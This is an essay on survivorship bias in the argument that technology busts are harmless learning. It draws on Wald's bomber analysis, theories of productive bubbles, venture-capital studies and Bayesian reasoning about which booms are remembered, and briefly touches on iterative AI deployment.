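# Survivorship bias in the argument that technology busts are harmless learning

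## The claim that technology busts are harmless learning

A technology boom is a steep rise in investment and prices around a new technology, and a bust is the steep fall that follows. British railways went through this in the 1830s, the 1840s and the 1860s, American railroads in the years up to 1873, and internet companies in the late 1990s. Many of their investors lost money, but the railways kept running and the internet still works. Some investors, founders and economists argue from this pattern that society can safely let technology booms overshoot, because the busts are survivable and leave useful assets and lessons behind. Several writers have theories of such a "productive bubble", a boom that leaves society better off even though its investors lose money.

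The argument was circulating widely again in 2025, as spending on artificial intelligence climbed. Harford (2025) joked in *Are bubbles good, actually?* that public discussion had jumped straight from denying that an AI bubble existed to accepting it because "bubbles are great".

### What Bezos and Altman said

Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, gave the argument its best-known recent form on 3 October 2025, on stage at Italian Tech Week in Turin. His interviewer was John Elkann, the chairman of Ferrari, who had run an internet startup in the same city during the dot-com boom and said that his instincts now were "of caution". Bezos answered with a distinction. In the transcript that The Singju Post published, he calls a banking bubble like the one that burst in 2008 "just bad". An industrial bubble is "not nearly as bad" and could even be good, because after the shake-out "society benefits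 from those inventions". (Paoli (2025), in *Jeff Bezos agrees with OpenAI’s Sam Altman*, has "investors" for the last word, which would make it a rather different claim. The Hill has "inventions" too.)

Bezos offered two cases. The biotech startups of the 1990s "all lost money" as a group, but the public got "a couple of life saving drugs". The companies that laid fibre-optic cable in the dot-com years went bankrupt, but "the fiber optic cable was still there and we got to ...". He acknowledged that bad projects get money too, saying "Every experiment gets funded". Bloomberg's *Bezos Says AI Spending Boom Is a Bubble That Will Pay Off* (2025) also carried that remark the same day. The biotech losses were large. Paoli cites a 2004 Wall Street Journal count that put the cumulative net losses of public biotech companies above $40 billion.

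Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had made a similar case that August at an on-the-record dinner with ten reporters in San Francisco, which Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* describes. PC Gamer's *Someone is going to lose a phenomenal amount of money*, which quotes The Verge's report of the dinner, takes its headline from his prediction about investors. Altman added that nobody knew who would lose, and that many other people would make a phenomenal amount. He expected "a huge net win" overall but said he might be wrong, a caveat that Paoli's later account omits. Nolan (2025), in *Wall Street isn’t worried about an AI bubble. Sam Altman is*, reports the same view, that some investors will get "very burnt" but the long-term value will outweigh their losses.

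Fortune (2025) reported in September that Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, had told a podcast that AI would create huge value and many people would lose a lot of money. He said there was "a lot of historical precedent" for both happening at once. Soon afterwards, Altman told reporters at a data-centre site in Texas that over "the many decades ahead of us, there will be booms and busts" (Fortune, 2025). He took for granted that everybody would be able to have another boom after each bust.

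Bezos and Altman say little about learning. The usual source for that claim is *Boom*, a book by Byrne Hobart and Tobias Huber, which Stratechery's *The Benefits of Bubbles* quotes at length. Hobart and Huber hold that a bubble pays for "trial and error done in parallel": many firms try many things at once, so progress that would have taken decades happens much faster. Stratechery's favourite example is a browser feature that Microsoft introduced in 1999, while competing with Netscape. It let a web page fetch new data without reloading, which made it practical to work in a browser. The feature was invented during a boom, but it is a poor example of learning from a bust because Microsoft neither failed nor took the idea from another company's failure.

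### The argument in premises

With the steps that speakers usually leave out put back in, the argument runs as follows:

1. Past technology busts were recoverable: those affected could return to roughly their earlier position and try again.
2. Those busts taught something, or left something behind, of lasting value.
3. Future failures will resemble them.
4. Therefore aggressive experimentation is justified, even if much of it fails.

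Whether past busts were recoverable depends on what happened to output, jobs and banks after each crash, compared with what would have happened without the boom. It also depends on whose recovery is counted, since society recovered from the fibre bust but the companies that laid the fibre never did. Even for whole societies, past busts seem to have been rougher than Bezos's examples suggest. British railway shares had fallen 85 percent on average by January 1850, according to Reuters' *There's no such thing as a 'good' bubble* (2025). In September 1873 the failure of Jay Cooke & Company, a bank heavily involved in financing American railroads, set off a panic and then a depression that lasted for the rest of the decade.

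The 1873 case also complicates the distinction between industrial and financial bubbles, because it was both. The dot-com bust may have been both too, with the financial damage coming later. Reuters attributes the mild downturn after 2000 to deep interest-rate cuts and deficit spending, and blames the same cheap money for the credit boom that ended in 2008. That account is contestable, but if it's right, an industrial bubble, which Bezos excuses, helped produce a financial one, which he condemns. William Quinn, a historian of bubbles, told Harford that a bursting bubble does limited damage when banks have stayed out of it, which suggests looking at who lent the money rather than at what it built.

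The claim about lasting value needs evidence that the asset or lesson survived the crash and that the mania was necessary to produce it. Fibre lasts, but Stratechery concedes that AI chips may be worth little after five years and hopes for lasting value from power plants and chip factories instead. Quinn points out that much of Europe planned its railways centrally, while Britain's bubble left it with a badly designed network, so Britain's railways do not show that it needed a bubble to get them. Evidence about lessons has to come from how people and organisations behave after their own failures, which stock charts don't show.

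History alone cannot establish that future failures will resemble past ones. That also requires an argument that the same causes are at work. Reuters doubts that they are in the case of AI, arguing that railways, cars and the internet were proven technologies during their bubbles, whereas the pursuit of human-level AI is still an experiment. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who studies the railway manias, similarly told Harford that people at least understood how railways worked. Also, if a past failure had been bad enough, nobody would be around to consult the record, so a record without catastrophe proves less than it seems to.

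### Wald's aircraft

The claim that technology busts are harmless learning rests on remembered booms, and not every boom is equally likely to be remembered. A selection effect is any process that makes some cases more likely than others to enter the evidence. Survivorship bias is the error of drawing conclusions only from cases that lasted long enough, or did well enough, to be observed. For instance, averaging the returns of today's mutual funds leaves out the funds that did badly and closed.

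The standard illustration of survivorship bias comes from the Second World War. The mathematician Abraham Wald worked on military problems in Columbia University's Statistical Research Group. He wanted to estimate how likely a hit on each part of an aircraft was to bring it down, but he had damage counts only from the aircraft that came back.

Wald (1980), in *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*, a set of wartime memoranda that reached print decades later, worked through an invented mission. Of 400 planes, 359 return: 240 with no hits, 68 with one, 29 with two, 12 with three and 10 with four. Assume that enemy fire accounts for all 41 missing planes, and that a plane survives any single hit with the same probability *q*, however many it has already taken. A plane with two hits then gets home with probability *q*², so each returning plane with two hits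 stands for 1/*q*² planes that took two hits (or would have, had the bullets been dummies). Adding up all the planes with at least one hit has to give 400 − 240 = 160:

68/*q* + 29/*q*² + 12/*q*³ + 10/*q*⁴ = 160

The solution is *q* ≈ 0.85, so an average hit brings down a plane about 15 percent of the time.

To extend his estimate from the whole plane to its parts, Wald assumed that hits fall evenly over the surface. The engines make up 26.9 percent of the area, so they should take the same share of the hits, but on the returning planes they have only 19.3 percent. The shortfall reflects planes that were hit in the engine and did not return. Dividing a part's share of the observed hits by its share of the area, then multiplying by 0.85, gives the chance of surviving a hit there, which is 0.61 for the engines.

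| Part | Share of surface area | Share of hits on returning planes | Chance that one hit downs the plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engines | 26.9% | 19.3% | 39% |
| Fuselage | 34.6% | 38.6% | 5% |
| Fuel system | 15.4% | 15.4% | 15% |
| Other parts | 23.1% | 26.7% | 2% |

Somebody who simply counted holes would have armoured the fuselage, which had twice as many as the engines.

In the popular story, the generals want to armour the parts with the most hits and Wald corrects them. Casselman looked for evidence of this scene for *The Legend of Abraham Wald* and found very little. The memoranda contain no advice about armour, and the group's policy was to answer the questions it got and leave decisions to the military. Casselman softened his verdict in a postscript after a reader pointed him to a note by W. Allen Wallis, the group's director of research. The note, which Conversable Economist (2020)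 reprints, says the military "was inclined to provide protection" for the parts with the most hits on returning planes. Wallis, writing in 1980, is decent testimony that the military leaned towards this mistake, but neither his note nor Casselman's article contains testimony that Wald confronted the generals about it. The famous picture of a bomber covered in red dots is modern. A caption in War History Online's *Statistician Abraham Wald’s Counterintuitive Insight Saved Lives* credits the concept to a designer in 2005 and notes that Wald's report had no illustration.

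Wald showed in his memoranda that damage to the surviving planes cannot by itself establish where a plane is vulnerable. The legend tends to leave out this warning, which matters more here than the armour. If every hole on every returning plane is in one area, hits elsewhere may always be fatal, or the enemy may never hit anywhere else. To tell which, Wald needed evidence from outside the sample about where bullets land, and he suggested using the dispersion of the guns or test firing with dummy bullets.

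A list of technologies that crashed and then flourished has the same defect. It leaves out the technologies that crashed and went nowhere, so it can't be used to estimate how often a crash leads to flourishing. That estimate requires a count of every technology that attracted a boom. The claim that busts are usually recoverable might be true, but it needs better support than the list.

### Recoverable and informative failures

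"Harmless learning" also implies that a failure is both recoverable and informative, though it can be either one without the other. A failure is recoverable, as in the first premise, if those affected can try again. It is informative if people notice it, can explain it, and can use what they learned in the next attempt.

Amazon recovered from the crash in its share price, but its managers learned almost nothing about their business from it. Bezos told Elkann that the price fell from $113 to $6 while the number of customers and the gross profit rose every month. The crash revealed no fault in how Amazon sold things, and anyone who had changed the business because of it would have learned the wrong lesson.

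The loss of one of Wald's bombers is the opposite case. Its crew may never fly again, but the missing planes enter the equation, which could not be used to estimate how deadly a hit is without them. The information is useful because other crews are still flying. If the whole air force had gone down on the first mission, the same facts about engines would have been true, but nobody could have acted on them.

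### A bankrupt railway and a collapsed bridge

So far "failure" has mostly meant investment failure, in which the people who financed a technology lose money. System failure is harm that the technology itself causes when it does something it should not. When a railway company goes bankrupt, its shareholders lose their money, but the trains may well keep running under a new owner. A railway bridge that collapses under a train kills passengers even if the company is solvent.

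In Bezos's account, some good comes of the bankruptcy because the asset survives and others get to use it. A collapsed bridge can't be bought cheaply and used by someone else. Shareholders also chose to take part and can ordinarily lose no more than they put in, while a dangerous system can hurt any number of people who never bought a share.

Bezos and Altman offered evidence about money, and they may be right about that, but this evidence doesn't justify a conclusion about experimentation in general. Paoli reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, said he would rather "misspend a couple hundred billion dollars" than be late to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. That comparison includes only the money wasted by hurrying, not the harm superintelligence might do. Hobart and Huber generalize more broadly. They defend speculation as a way of paying for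 risky and exploratory projects, but they criticize "a societal aversion to risk" in finance, politics, education, science and technology alike, using "risk" to cover both a shareholder's loss and a passenger's death.

Bezos's own biotech example shows that a society can treat risk to investors and risk to patients differently. Those companies were free to lose their investors' money, but they could not sell a new drug without clinical trials.

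In AI safety, the argument takes the form of iterative deployment, which means releasing AI systems in steps and using lessons from each release to make the next one safer. OpenAI in particular has defended this policy. The lessons are supposed to come from failures of the AI systems rather than of the companies that build them, so the survival of railways and the internet after their builders went bankrupt gives the policy very little support.

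## How a bust can leave a society better off

The economic case for productive bubbles is stronger than Bezos and Altman made it sound. Economists and historians have described several ways a boom can ruin its investors and still leave the country richer. These mechanisms can fail independently, so evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

### Innovators keep little of what they create

When a company invents something useful, most of the benefit goes to other people. Customers get more than they paid for, and competitors copy the invention, which pushes its price down. Harford illustrates this with the "alchemist's fallacy". If somebody works out how to turn lead into gold, soon everybody will know how, and gold won't be worth much. According to Harford, the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovating companies in the United States kept 3.7 percent of the value of their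 new ideas between 1948 and 2001.

Economists call these benefits to outsiders spillovers. A company deciding whether to pay for research ignores them, so it turns down projects that would be well worth the money for society. In *Kindleberger Cycles* (2021), Randall Morck, an economist at the University of Alberta, puts the private return on corporate research at 10 to 15 percent a year and the social return, which counts everybody's gains, at well over 40 percent. Morck concludes that companies do far too little research in normal times and that manias may make up some of the shortfall.

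Suppose three projects cost $100 million each and a company keeps a quarter of the value it creates, which is roughly in line with Morck's rates.

| Project | Total value created | Company's share | Company's profit or loss | Society's net gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | $600m | $150m | +$50m | +$500m |
| Near miss | $300m | $75m | −$25m | +$200m |
| Dud | $0 | $0 | −$100m | −$100m |

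The last column counts the company as part of society. A sober investor with good foresight would fund only the success. The near miss loses a quarter of its investors' money, but gives society a net gain of twice the project's cost. In a mania, investors fund near misses and many duds. Society still gains from these extra projects overall if there are fewer than two duds for every near miss. With exactly two, investors lose $225 million of the $300 million they put into the three projects, and society breaks even.

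Society loses the labour and materials that went into a failed venture, which can be worth much less than the fall in share prices. Hobart and Huber (2024) write that almost $6 trillion "evaporated" after the dot-com collapse. Much of that was paper wealth that nobody had ever spent on anything, and when somebody bought at the top, somebody else sold and kept the money.

Nordhaus's estimate of 3.7 percent is good evidence that spillovers are large, but it isn't a rate to apply to each project. Using it in place of a quarter would make the case look overwhelming, because a $100 million project would have to create $2.7 billion of value before the company broke even. But if innovators needed a 27-fold gain to cover their costs, hardly any company would do research in ordinary times, and plenty do it at a profit.

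Governments have less disruptive ways to encourage research, such as patents and subsidies, but Morck thinks both work badly. A long patent gives its owner less reason to invent again soon and hinders people who want to build on the current invention. It also attracts firms that collect patents to sue, one of which won $612.5 million from the maker of the BlackBerry phone. Morck also cites findings that state-funded research earns lower returns than private research. He allows that the benefits of basic science may appear abroad, decades later, or as better health rather than higher output. Estimates of its return could easily miss these benefits, so the comparison is weaker evidence against subsidies than it looks.

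Morck calls comparisons of the gains and losses from bubbles "remarkably rare". He cites a model by the economist Kevin Lansing in which technology bubbles end in costly crashes. In this model, a bubble benefits society if the technology's social return is more than 2.5 times its private return. Morck concludes that corporate research meets this condition, but his most cautious figures, a social return of 40 percent and a private return of 15 percent, give a ratio of only about 2.7.

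Those are also average returns, and the case for a mania depends on the return on the *extra* research it pays for. In one set of estimates that Morck reports, the social return on research by listed American firms fell from the mid-1990s as capital flooded in, but stayed very high, at around 60 to 80 percent. The extra research may well have been worth funding, but it probably returned less per dollar than the research companies would have done anyway.

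### Fibre at bankruptcy prices

Spillovers are a reason for society to want more investment than a prudent investor would make. Carlota Perez, who studies technological revolutions, has a theory about what later happens to what imprudent investors build. She counts five revolutions since the late eighteenth century: the original Industrial Revolution, steam and railways, steel and electricity, oil and mass production, and information technology.

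Perez and Rutherford's *Financial bubbles and economic crises*, an interview from the aftermath of the 2008 crash, describes the stages a new technology goes through. In the "installation" period, which takes two or three turbulent decades, financiers pour money into the technology, inequality grows, and speculation builds to a frenzy and then a crash. A recession follows, and then "deployment", another two or three decades in which the technology spreads through the whole economy and more people share in the gains. Perez's examples of deployment include the Victorian boom and the decades after the Second World War.

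Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, applies this to the fibre-optic cable of the dot-com years. He argues that the fibre in effect "existed for free" because the companies that laid it went bankrupt, and that this is why so much of the internet could be free to use. A company that spends $1 billion building a network has to charge enough to recover that money. If the company fails and somebody buys the network for $100 million, the new owner can make a profit at far lower prices, and customers can start businesses that would not have been viable at the old prices.

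Part of this gain is only a transfer to customers, who pay less, from the builder's lenders and shareholders, who lost $900 million. The gain to society comes from the extra use people make of a network already in the ground. Thompson gives no figures for what the fibre's buyers paid or how much extra use followed, so it's hard to say how large that gain was.

Hobart and Huber write that a quarter of the American railroad system was in bankruptcy by 1894, but the tracks were still there. Cheap freight helped create some of the first national brands, and Hobart and Huber credit that era's overbuilding for the quality of American freight rail today.

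Perez does not think that a golden age automatically follows a crash, though she says in The Irish Times' *Brace for a crash before the golden age of AI* (2025), "I have not seen a golden age happening without a crash." She told Rutherford that the outcome depends on politics, because governments may regulate finance and redistribute wealth after the crash, or they may side with people who want the speculation to continue. She also noted that mass production served Keynesian democracies, Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union alike. A theory of beneficial bubbles should not overlook the Depression and the world war that came between the crash of 1929 and the golden age she places after it.

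The theory's timing is also unclear. In the interview with Rutherford, Perez said that governments had left the power of finance intact after the dot-com crash and that the turning point had only now "really arrived". In 2025 the Irish Times column, which follows her in treating AI as part of the same revolution, still placed the world in the manic installation phase. Another Stratechery essay tentatively identified the golden age with the two decades after the dot-com crash. If people who accept the theory can't agree on whether the last golden age has happened, they can't use it to predict when, or whether, the next bust will benefit society.

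### Many attempts at once

Hobart and Huber focus more on what people try out during a boom than on cables. They distinguish two kinds of bubble. In an "inflection" bubble, investors decide that the future will be very different from the past and bet on things vastly better than what exists, such as Amazon's unlimited shelf space compared with a bookshop's. In a "mean-reversion" bubble, such as the one in subprime mortgages, investors bet on small differences in the returns from familiar assets. Hobart and Huber think inflection bubbles do less harm and more lasting good.

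A simple calculation shows what parallel experiments can buy. Say that ten approaches to a problem each have a 10 percent chance of working, independently of the others, and that each takes a year to try. Trying all ten at once gives a 65 percent chance that at least one works within the year. Trying them one at a time and stopping at the first success gives the same 65 percent, but it may take ten years. The slow way needs about 6.5 attempts on average instead of 10, so a boom pays for roughly half as many attempts again in order to have the answer years earlier. (The slow way has another advantage that the sum leaves out, which is that each attempt can learn from the one before.)

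A shared mania also helps companies that depend on each other. Hobart and Huber's example is the early commercial internet. Internet providers and search engines made online shops more viable, online shops led to advertising, advertising paid for free content, and free content gave people a reason to buy internet access. A cautious investor looking at any one of these businesses alone might have waited for the others to exist. Morck makes the same point about telephones, which are a poor investment for the only person who owns one.

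Besides the browser feature that Microsoft introduced in 1999, Thompson credits the dot-com boom with bringing nearly all Americans online, which gave later internet companies their customers and many of their workers. In his account, the boom also changed how companies ran large websites. Most start-ups bought expensive servers from Sun Microsystems, but Hotmail ran the user-facing part of its service on cheap standard machines with free software. Yahoo switched to such machines as it grew, and Google, founded in 1998, used them for everything, which let it expand at a lower cost than Sun's customers could.

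All of this happened during the boom, but it is harder to show that the boom caused it. Linux, the free operating system that Google used, dates from 1991. The move to cheap machines also saved money, which companies try to do in lean times too. Thompson's closest comparison is virtual reality, which large companies developed out of their own budgets, without a comparable bubble. Since late 2020, Meta's virtual reality division has had revenue of $10.8 billion and costs of $83.2 billion. Thompson wonders how much more innovation a crowd of start-ups would have produced. They might have produced a lot, but another possible explanation for the division's losses is that few people want to wear a headset.

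The bigger difficulty is that the calculation above assumed ten different approaches. If all ten companies back the same one, the chance of success is 10 percent and nine of them have wasted their money. In Morck's explanation of manias, investors copy whoever seems to be getting rich because nobody can calculate the value of a truly new technology. This copying brings in money, but it also tends to reduce the variety of projects that get funded. Harford quotes the *Edinburgh Review* on the British railway boom of the 1830s, when "two, three or four rival lines" would start up at the same time between the same places, although the extra lines would have taught investors little.

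An inflection bubble is also hard to recognise while it is going on, because the definition depends on what investors believe about the future, and they can believe just as firmly in a technology that never works. Hobart and Huber also stretch the category by listing the Apollo program among the products of bubbles. Apollo had a vision and a great deal of money but no share price to crash, so it looks more like evidence that a society can get the commitment without the mania. Their book may not be the right source for a test of what counts as an inflection bubble. Thompson described it as an exhortation, with few charts and little microeconomics, and Hobart agreed.

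### Start-ups that raised money in hot markets

There is better evidence on whether easy money changes which experiments investors fund. *Investment cycles and startup innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2013) tracked 12,285 American start-ups that first received early-stage venture capital between 1985 and 2004, and recorded their status at the end of 2010. It sorted the quarters in that period into busier and quieter ones by the number of start-ups funded. The last three rows of the table cover only companies that went public.

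| | Busier quarters | Quieter quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Start-ups funded per quarter | 213 | 95 |
| Share that failed | 32% | 18% |
| Share that went public | 10% | 13% |
| Average value on going public | $376m | $200m |
| Patents from the first three years | 6.5 | 5.4 |
| Citations per patent | 8.4 | 5.5 |

Start-ups funded in busy quarters failed more often than those funded in quiet ones, but they were worth more when they succeeded. If investors had simply become careless in busy times, the successes should have been worth less. Multiplying the share of start-ups that went public by their average value gives about $38 million for each one funded in a busy quarter and $26 million for each one funded in a quiet quarter. This measure is crude because it leaves out acquisitions and the extra money the busy-quarter companies raised before going public ($51 million on average, against $32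 million).

The pattern held when Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf allowed for differences in industry, age and location. Moving from a quarter at the 25th percentile of activity to one at the 75th raised a start-up's chance of failure from 20 to 35 percent and added $54 million to its value if it went public. The effect on failure shrank by more than half, but didn't disappear, when they left out start-ups funded from 1998 to 2000. A few giant successes could have produced the difference in value, so they checked the median company as well as the average and found the same pattern.

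Some quarters might have been busy because promising but risky technologies came along. To separate the effect of money from the effect of opportunity, the study used the amount that leveraged buyout funds had raised five to eight quarters earlier. These funds buy established companies, often in old industries, so their fund-raising should have little to do with new inventions. But pension funds and university endowments tend to put money into buyout funds and venture funds together, so when one kind of fund raises more, the other usually does too. Start-ups funded when money was plentiful for this reason showed the same pattern, and more strongly. The method assumes that buyout fund-raising doesn't predict how risky start-ups will be two years later. A general wave of optimism could break that assumption, but this is still much better evidence than a list of famous companies.

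The same investors also behaved differently in busy times than in quiet ones, so amateurs entering the market do not fully explain the result. Experienced venture capitalists accounted for most of the larger successes. For less experienced ones, there was no clear evidence that companies funded in hot markets were worth more when they succeeded, although they failed more often. Rhodes-Kropf told MIT Sloan that in hot times everything that would have got money before still gets it, "plus new, more radical things". The table is consistent with that description, as about 21 start-ups from each busy quarter eventually went public, compared with about 12 from each quiet one.

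This is probably the strongest evidence for productive bubbles, but it is about plentiful money rather than manias. The study counted half of all quarters as busy, including many that nobody would call a bubble. It also measures what companies were worth to their owners and how often other inventors cited their patents, but not the gain to society or the damage that a crash does to people outside the start-ups.

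### Do economies that allow manias win?

Morck goes further than the others, arguing that manias may help explain why some countries became rich at all. He opens with a 2008 remark by Alan Greenspan, the former Federal Reserve chairman, that "There were no bubbles in the Soviet Union". The cycles in Morck's title are the manias, panics and crashes that the economic historian Charles Kindleberger traced back to the 1600s. In Morck's telling, almost every one left something behind. The British canal manias left canals, the crash of 1847 left railways, the crash of 1929 left power grids and telephone networks, and the crash of 2000 left mobile phones and the internet.

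He then adds an evolutionary argument. Established interests usually try to block new technologies, and societies have tended to stay inventive only for short periods. A mania can overwhelm that resistance with money and enthusiasm. A country that industrialises faster than its rivals has more tax revenue and a stronger military, so others copy it, and the institutions that allow manias spread even though individual investors keep losing their savings. This might also explain why governments pass strict rules after a crash and then let them lapse. His main comparison is between Britain and France. British manias built canals and railways, and the telegraph crossed the country. France had suppressed share speculation after the Mississippi Company disaster in 1720, and it had only 750 miles of telegraph wire by 1852.

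Morck infers the value of manias mostly from economies that went through them and came out rich. He writes that stock markets prone to manias financed the early industrialisation of *all* large high-income economies. Even if he is right, we would still need to know how many economies had manias and stayed poor, and how many got rich with few manias. Wald could not inspect the bombers that went down, but the economies that lose this competition can be counted, because by Morck's own account they usually imitate the winners instead of disappearing.

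Morck's own history includes busts with doubtful benefits. In the mania of 1825, British investors bought the bonds of the new Latin American republics, and a debt crisis followed. Another boom in southern Latin America ended in a second debt crisis in 1890. Morck concludes of the first that "the new republics were established", but that is a rather low standard for a successful bubble, since most of Latin America did not become rich.

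France is also hard to fit into the argument. In the comparison with Britain, it is the country that restrained speculation and fell behind. But it is also a large high-income economy, so it belongs among the countries whose industrialisation Morck attributes to mania-prone markets. Both could be true of different decades, but then the argument depends on when each was true, which one count of telegraph wire in 1852 cannot show. France fell behind in telegraphs and still became rich, which may even be evidence against the idea that manias are essential.

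Causation could also run the other way. Morck cites a model by Tomohiro Hirano and Noriyuki Yanagawa in which bubbles draw capital into promising middle-income economies but rarely into poor ones. If growth prospects attract manias, rich countries will have had many manias whether or not they helped. And the Soviet Union differed from the United States in so many other ways that its lack of bubbles explains very little.

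Alternatively, stock markets may be useful and manias an unfortunate side effect. Competition between countries would then favour stock markets, and the manias would spread with them. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would have to compare economies that all had working stock markets but differed in how often and how violently those markets boomed. The lapsing of post-crash rules is not enough to decide between them, because Morck himself mentions ordinary reasons for it, such as lobbying by banks and investors' short memories. His advice that governments should accept that manias will recur and try to make them less damaging is consistent with both explanations.

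### What has to be true for the benefits to arrive

A mania can correct underinvestment only in sectors where it exists. Morck cites estimates that the social return on research far exceeds the private return in pharmaceuticals, exceeds it by somewhat less in computers, and barely exceeds it in general machinery. Investors choose a sector because others are getting rich there, and that sector may not have large spillovers.

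The cheap assets left by a bust can benefit society only if they outlast the companies that built them. AI chips may not, but Thompson quotes Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, who expects the buildings and power supply around them to last 15 to 20 years. People also have to want the assets later, in the places where they were built, because a badly routed railway lasts as long as a good one but is less useful.

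Experiments have to run long enough to produce a result. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2011) argue in *Financing Risk and Bubbles of Innovation* that investors back more innovative projects when they see little "financing risk", the risk that a promising company won't be able to raise its next round of money. A crash suddenly raises that risk. Some start-ups then run out of money and fail before anyone can find out whether their ideas would have worked.

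The results also have to reach other people. Thompson thinks they do in AI, where a leading model often keeps its lead for weeks rather than years. Patents, which Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf use to measure innovation, both help and hinder this, because a patent publishes an invention but stops others from using it freely.

Finally, the losses have to stay with the investors, which Quinn said is more likely when banks have stayed out of the boom. When investors have borrowed, their defaults weaken the lenders, who then cut off credit to healthy businesses. *Predictable Financial Crises*, a study of post-war crises around the world by Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues, found that after three years of rapid growth in both credit and asset prices, the chance of a financial crisis within the next three years was about 40 percent, compared with about 7 percent in normal times. Morck notes that small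 shareholders borrowed heavily in the 1920s boom but not in the 1990s, which may partly explain why the two crashes had such different consequences.

This last condition is in tension with the benefit that boosters of bubbles mention most often, the assets left behind. Young research companies have little to offer a bank as security, so they mostly raise money by selling shares, whereas a company that builds a network or a railway can borrow against it. By Thompson's account, shareholders bore most of the dot-com start-ups' losses, while debt was a problem among the telecoms companies that laid the fibre. The assets most likely to survive a bust are often the easiest to borrow against, so the booms that leave the most behind may also spread their losses furthest.

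## Which booms are remembered and which are left out

Lists of technology bubbles usually include the same few: canals, railways, electricity, cars and the internet. PWL Capital, an investment firm, discusses several of them and calls such bubbles "an empirical fact in the historical data". Pástor and Veronesi (2009), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, quote a stronger claim from The Economist of September 2000: "Every previous technological revolution has created a speculative bubble."

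That may be true, but whoever compiles such a list starts with technologies that changed the world and then looks back for a crash in their share prices. Perez's five revolutions, for instance, all succeeded. This method leaves out booms that came to nothing, important technologies that spread without a crash, and booms that kept going.

People who want a cautionary tale cite different booms. *Bubble Investing* (Goetzmann, 2015) describes *The Great Mirror of Folly*, a lavish Dutch book of satirical prints, poems and plays collected to preserve the memory of the crash of 1720. Charles Mackay used redrawn versions of its pictures in his nineteenth-century classic on popular delusions, which is still in print. These two books are probably part of why investors still hear about the South Sea Bubble whenever share prices rise.

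### A hundred imaginary booms

Selective memory can make technology booms seem beneficial more often than they were. Suppose 20 of 100 booms left something of lasting value, and people remember each of those with probability 0.9 and each of the others with probability 0.1. On average, they will remember 18 of the 20 beneficial booms and 8 of the other 80. Beneficial booms will then make up 18 of the 26 they remember, or about 69 percent, even though only 20 percent of all the booms were beneficial.

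Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, gives the same answer in a form that is easier to vary. Write *B* for "beneficial" and *R* for "remembered":

P(*B* | *R*) / P(not *B* | *R*) = [P(*B*) / P(not *B*)] × [P(*R* | *B*) / P(*R* | not *B*)]

The odds that a remembered boom was beneficial equal the odds that any boom was beneficial, multiplied by how many times likelier people are to remember a beneficial boom than another one. Here that is 20/80 × 0.9/0.1 = 2.25, or a probability of 69 percent.

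All three inputs are invented, because nobody has counted every technology boom or measured how likely each kind is to appear in an essay about bubbles. The table shows what share of remembered booms would be beneficial under other assumptions.

| True share of beneficial booms | Both kinds equally memorable | Beneficial ones 3 times as memorable | 9 times | 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 32% | 51% |
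| 20% | 20% | 43% | 69% | 83% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 95% |

The two probabilities of remembering affect the expected share of beneficial booms on the list only through their ratio. If people remembered 9 percent of beneficial booms and 1 percent of the others, the list would be much shorter, but the expected share would still be 69 percent. Adding examples remembered in the same selective way wouldn't correct the bias.

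In practice, we have the list and must infer the true share of beneficial booms. If 69 percent of the booms on a list were beneficial, the true share could be 69 percent if beneficial booms are as memorable as the others, 43 percent if they are 3 times as memorable, 20 percent if they are 9 times as memorable, or 10 percent if they are 20 times as memorable. We can't tell from the list alone which of these is right.

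The bias could also go the other way. If the two probabilities were swapped, people would remember 90 percent of the useless booms and 10 percent of the useful ones, as someone who collects examples of folly might. They would remember 2 useful booms and 72 useless ones, and would think that only 3 percent of booms do any good. An optimist and a pessimist could disagree this much about the same 100 booms even if both quoted history accurately.

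Wald solved a similar problem with evidence from outside his sample of returning planes. The equivalent here is a list of booms compiled without regard to how each boom ended.

### Technologies with and without bubbles

Goldfarb and Kirsch, in *Bubbles and Crashes*, went some way towards such a list. They wanted to know why some new technologies set off bubbles and others don't, and they objected that earlier writers had mostly studied the bubbles. They compared this to studying the diets of racehorses that won the Triple Crown. Even if all the winners ate plenty of oats, we couldn't tell whether oats helped without knowing what the losers ate.

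Their main sample is 58 major innovations that appeared between 1850 and 1970. They took these from the literature on "long waves", slow upswings and downswings in the economy. For each innovation they read old newspapers and business histories, and where no share price index existed they sometimes built one. They then tested their explanation for the bubbles on 30 newer technologies, including the internet, liquid crystal displays and laparoscopic surgery. The publisher's figure of 88 technologies is the 58 plus these 30.

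Only some of the innovations had a boom and bust. In radio's, shares in the Radio Corporation of America rose from $43 in January 1926 to $568 in September 1929, then fell to $15 in 1932. Goldfarb and Kirsch found weaker booms and busts in television and the telephone. They found no speculation in insulin, despite its dramatic effect on children's health, and no boom and bust in polyester or the laser.

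Sorescu, Sorescu and colleagues (2018), in *Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles*, tested 51 major innovations introduced between 1825 and 2000. They detected bubbles in about 73 percent, according to INFORMS's *A study of 175 years of stock market activity* (2018), an announcement from the journal's publisher. That figure is probably too high for important technologies in general, because the study looked for bubbles in the share prices of each innovation's parent companies, and innovations without a listed parent could not be tested. Even so, about a quarter of the innovations tested showed no bubble, which is hard to reconcile with The Economist's "every".

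The definition of a bubble matters too. Goldfarb and Kirsch reserve the word for a boom and bust in which inexperienced or foolish investors drove up the price. In 1879 investors would pay only $50 for a $100 share in Alexander Graham Bell's telephone company. Within months, after a settlement with its main rival, the last shares in the issue sold for $600. Shares in its successor rose from $145 to $296 between October 1881 and March 1883, halved by the summer of 1884, and later recovered part of the loss. Goldfarb and Kirsch could not establish whether Bell's buyers were foolish or had simply noticed that the company no longer faced a dangerous competitor. If historians can't classify an invention as famous as the telephone, any percentage based on such classifications is somewhat uncertain.

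Goldfarb and Kirsch identify four factors that made a bubble more likely. One is uncertainty about who will profit. In the early 1920s nobody knew whether the money in radio would come from broadcasting, selling sets or making transmitters, so investors could bet on all three. The Supreme Court reduced this uncertainty for the telephone when it upheld Bell's patents. Another factor is the presence of companies whose fortunes depend on the technology, because investors can't speculate on it unless they can buy shares in such a company.

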